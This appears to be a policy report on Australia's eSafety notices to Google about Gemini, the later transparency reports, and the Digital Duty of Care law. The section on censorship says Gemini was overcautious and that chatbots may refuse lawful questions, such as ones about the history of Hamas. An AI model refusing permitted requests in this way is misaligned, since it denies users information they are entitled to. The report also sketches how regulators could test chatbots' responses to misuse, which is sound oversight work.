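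If X had won completely, companies could have answered a notice with their own account of how well they met the Expectations, and eSafety could not have insisted on figures. The tribunal's condition restricts eSafety much less, since the Expectations already cover unlawful material, complaints and the enforcement of a company's own rules.

eSafety's account of the case gives no date for the decision, but listed the case as finalised in February 2026. It does not mention Grok, X's chatbot. In November 2026 eSafety's web page on TVE notices still had answers from Google, Meta, WhatsApp, Reddit and Telegram but none from X. X may have answered since the ruling, but eSafety has not published a summary there.

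Telegram answered eSafety's notice five months late, and in February 2025 eSafety gave it an infringement notice for A$957,780. That is more than the A$782,500 maximum for a single breach, which suggests that eSafety counted several breaches. Telegram did not pay. In April it asked the Federal Court to review the matter, arguing that the company named in the original notice, Telegram FZ-LLC, was not the "provider" of the Telegram service and that eSafety had not properly "given" it that notice. Telegram dropped the case in November 2025. The eSafety Commissioner's account does not mention any payment since.

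Telegram withdrew before there was a ruling on either argument, so another foreign company could try them again. eSafety's power is therefore reasonably secure in law, but slow to enforce against a company that resists. Google did not resist and answered in about nine weeks.

### Gemini in the later reports

On 22 July 2024, two months after Google answered the Notice, eSafety gave a different kind of notice to Google and seven other providers: Apple, Discord, Meta, Microsoft, Skype, Snap and WhatsApp. Each provider must report every six months for two years on CSEA, including grooming, and on sexual extortion. Google's reports could therefore update the figure of 86 user reports about CSEA, but not the figure of 258 about terrorism and violent extremism.

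eSafety published the first results in August 2025 in *A baseline for online safety transparency*, which covers the second half of 2024 up to 15 December. The report includes a section on what companies do to limit AI-generated CSEA.

eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 2*, published in February 2026, covers the first half of 2025. In that period Google used tools on Gemini to detect new CSEA, meaning images or videos that nobody has yet confirmed and added to a database. It did the same on YouTube and, for accounts flagged as suspicious, on Drive, but not in Gmail, Chat, Meet or Messages. Gemini was therefore better protected in this respect than Google's email. The published findings do not specify whether the tools examined what users uploaded, what Gemini produced, or both.

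In the second half of 2025, Google began using hash-matching to find known CSEA videos on Gemini, Chat and Gmail, according to eSafety's *Periodic notice Report 3*. In its 2024 answers, Google had described hash-matching on Gemini only for uploaded images.

eSafety published the third report in July 2026. Coverage such as Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia finds serious gaps in Big Tech's response to child sexual abuse*, concentrated on the failures of Apple, Meta, Google and others to detect sexual extortion and abuse. Google, for instance, used language analysis to look for sexual extortion on YouTube but not in Chat, Meet or Messages.

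The published snapshots of the second and third reports don't give the number of user reports about Gemini or the number of confirmed cases, so they don't show whether the figure of 86 has since gone up or down. eSafety publishes companies' fuller answers, including some about generative AI, in a separate interactive summary.

According to the third report, Google received no user reports of CSEA on Google Messages from anywhere in the world in six months. eSafety pointed out that reporting required a "lengthy and complicated webform". Gemini's thumbs-down button is far easier to use, so the difference between its 86 reports and the zero from Messages would reflect the reporting methods more than the services themselves.

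Snap's answers suggest that people seldom report things even when an app prompts them. When Snapchat warned Australian teenagers about a message from a possibly risky sender, 99.64% opened the message and 0.30% reported or blocked the sender. Many of those senders were probably harmless, so the 0.30% doesn't measure how often teenagers report abuse. Still, it makes the lower reporting rates one might assume for Gemini more plausible.

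In November 2026 the March 2025 report was still the only one on eSafety's page of answers about TVE, so there is nothing newer to compare. The page shows no later notice asking about TVE on Gemini, though eSafety may have sent one and not yet published the answers. This gap is disappointing because a single follow-up question could have established whether Google had added the missing check for known terrorist images.

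### From expectations to a duty

The law behind the notices is about to change. Parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care legislation on 25 November 2026, by 36 votes to 23 in the Senate and 97 to 43 in the House of Representatives (ABC News, *Australia passes online safety law, putting Big Tech at risk*, 2026). The government's stated reason was a statutory review, which found that the Online Safety Act had not kept pace with rapid changes online (Office of Impact Analysis, *Digital Duty of Care Model for Online Safety*, 2026).

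The law covers AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps. According to *Australia Passes Digital Duty of Care Law* (Faisal, 2026), companies must take appropriate action, as far as is reasonably practicable, to provide a safe online environment for Australians. Unlike the Expectations, the duty is enforceable, and companies that breach it can face a penalty.

The Australian Government's draft *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), released on 8 September, details how this would work. Parliament amended the bill before passing it, so the Act may differ on some points. In November, a report of the same title by the Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee (2026) still listed risk assessments, transparency measures and investigative powers among the bill's main provisions.

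Both harms in the Gemini figures appear in the draft's list of "seriously harmful" material. The list includes material relating to child sexual abuse or exploitation, material that supports a listed terrorist organisation, and material that encourages or praises a terrorist act. Its terrorism clauses are somewhat narrower than the Notice's description of TVE, which also included material glorifying violent extremist ideologies. They might not cover propaganda for a movement that the government has not listed, although the clauses on extreme violence and on instructions for crimes could cover some of it. The Minister could also add categories to the list.

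Under the draft, whether a safeguard is "reasonably practicable" depends on how likely and serious the harm is, what the company knows or should know about it, what remedies exist, and whether their cost or effect on privacy is grossly disproportionate to the risk. Under that test, Google would have found it hard to justify leaving out the check for terrorist images on the basis of cost. It could more plausibly have argued that the check would prevent little harm.

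Companies would also have to assess their risks in writing, at least once a year and before any change that could introduce new ones. Google would have had to write one assessment before it let users upload images to its chatbot in July 2023, and another before it added image generation in February 2024. In each assessment, a company would have to cover all reasonably foreseeable risks, list its measures against them, and explain how well it expects those measures to work and why. eSafety could demand a copy within 30 days. If Google concluded from its testing that "no changes were needed", it would have to write down its reasons.

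On 28 October the House passed the bill with an added requirement on chatbots, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), which relays a Guardian report. Platforms would have to ban chatbot material or conduct that simulates emotional intimacy and fosters a child's dependence in place of human relationships. The requirement does not concern terrorism, but it shows that legislators had begun to treat chatbots as a source of harm in their own right.

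### What companies would have to publish

The draft replaces the notices that eSafety sent in 2024 with "transparency reports". eSafety could ask for one report or a series, and could ask about the extent of a harm, how effective a safeguard is, or how a service performs against a specified benchmark. The draft explicitly mentions questions, which should keep companies from repeating X's argument about "manner and form". It also lets a company ask the tribunal to review eSafety's decision to send a notice, so disputes will probably continue.

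A second power could matter more for figures like 258. eSafety could order a whole class of services to publish information on their own websites, including:

- the number and type of complaints they receive
- how they dealt with those complaints, and how many they did not deal with
- how many people actively use the service.

With this information about Gemini, readers could compare the number of complaints with the number of users and see what Google did about the complaints. An order covering all large chatbots would also let them compare Google's figures with other companies'. But if eSafety let each company define its own categories, it could easily end up with another mixed figure like the 258.

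The draft still requires companies to comply only as far as they are capable. A company that has never counted its confirmed reports might still be able to say so without penalty, at least the first time. An order to publish the number in future would give it a strong reason to start counting.

### Penalties and timing

The government first proposed a maximum penalty of A$109 million. It agreed to raise this to 5% of a company's global revenue to win the Greens' support in the Senate, ABC News reported. Australians also gain new powers to pursue damages, according to Information Age's *Digital Duty of Care could cost Big Tech billions* (2026).

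The September draft set the penalty for failing to answer a transparency notice at a tenth of the penalty for breaching the duty. Under it, a company could have faced a penalty of about A$10.9 million for refusing to answer, compared with A$782,500 under the rules that applied to Google in 2024.

Under the draft, the duty begins a year after the bill becomes law through royal assent, in late November 2027 at the earliest. The draft abolishes the Expectations and the enforceable industry codes and standards on the same day. Until then, eSafety can keep using notices like the one it sent Google. The duty may be short-lived, because opposition leader Angus Taylor has promised to repeal the law if the Liberal Party wins the 2028 election.

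### The dispute over censorship

Google opposed the bill, warning alongside Meta, TikTok and Snap that it would lead to censorship. The Commissioner rejected the warning (Stan, 2026, *Australia's online safety chief rejects censorship fears over new bill*). The US ambassador similarly argued that vaguely defined harms and penalties of up to 5% of global revenue would push platforms to censor lawful speech.

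eSafety replied that internet companies rely on engagement to make money, according to iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech*. The point is presumably that a company which deletes too much drives away the users it earns money from, and so has a reason to hold back.

That argument is decent for social networks but weaker for chatbots. Google loses very little when Gemini refuses a question about the history of Hamas, while an answer that praises an attack could become evidence in a penalty case. Gemini was already overcautious in February 2024, without any such law. The draft's allowance for what is reasonably practicable should reduce the pressure to refuse, but companies would have to guess how eSafety and the courts will read it. The censorship warning seems overstated for the law as a whole, but fairly reasonable for how chatbots might handle terrorism.

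This is a weak argument against the transparency powers, though, because a company can publish how many complaints it upheld without blocking anything.

### Checking the answers

In November 2026, Inman Grant marked ten years as Commissioner with a statement that said regulators still lack the technical skill and legal power to examine platforms and AI systems independently. The Commissioner argued that they need both because a company's policies and assurances cannot establish whether its safeguards work. Telecompaper reported the statement in *eSafety Commissioner calls for greater technical scrutiny of online platforms*.

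The Gemini disclosure fits this argument, since eSafety did not verify Google's 2024 answers. Even an honest company can get such answers wrong. After eSafety published X's answers to the 2023 notice, X told it that one of them, about detecting livestreamed child abuse, was inaccurate because of "an inadvertent error". eSafety learned of that mistake from X, and it corrected its description of the 258 Gemini reports only after Google raised the problem.

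Under the September draft, eSafety could require anyone with information about compliance to hand over documents or answer questions under oath. A person who refused could face up to 12 months in prison. eSafety could use this power to ask for the results of Google's adversarial tests, or for the records of the staff who reviewed the 258 complaints, if Google still had them.

eSafety could also test services itself. The draft allows its staff to open accounts under false identities, which it calls "sock puppet identities", whatever a service's terms of use say. They could use these accounts to see how a service responds and to generate material with AI. Approved university researchers could test services under false identities too, but the draft gives only the Commissioner express permission to generate material.

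Testing could work quite well for terrorism content. Testers could ask Gemini for a recruitment leaflet in several languages, record how often it produced one, and repeat the test after each major update. They could also use the same prompts on Grok and ChatGPT to compare them fairly, which user reports don't allow.

Testing would work much less well for child abuse material, because the draft does not let eSafety generate anything that is a crime to produce or possess. The same limit might rule out some terrorist material. Testers could check whether a chatbot refuses milder requests, but eSafety would still depend on the company's own records for the worst material.

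Tests of this kind also measure how a chatbot responds to attempted misuse, not how many people have tried to misuse it. To count those people, eSafety would need Google's logs of prompts and answers, or at least a well-chosen sample of them. The results of Google's own sampling of Gemini's answers would be a sensible place to start.
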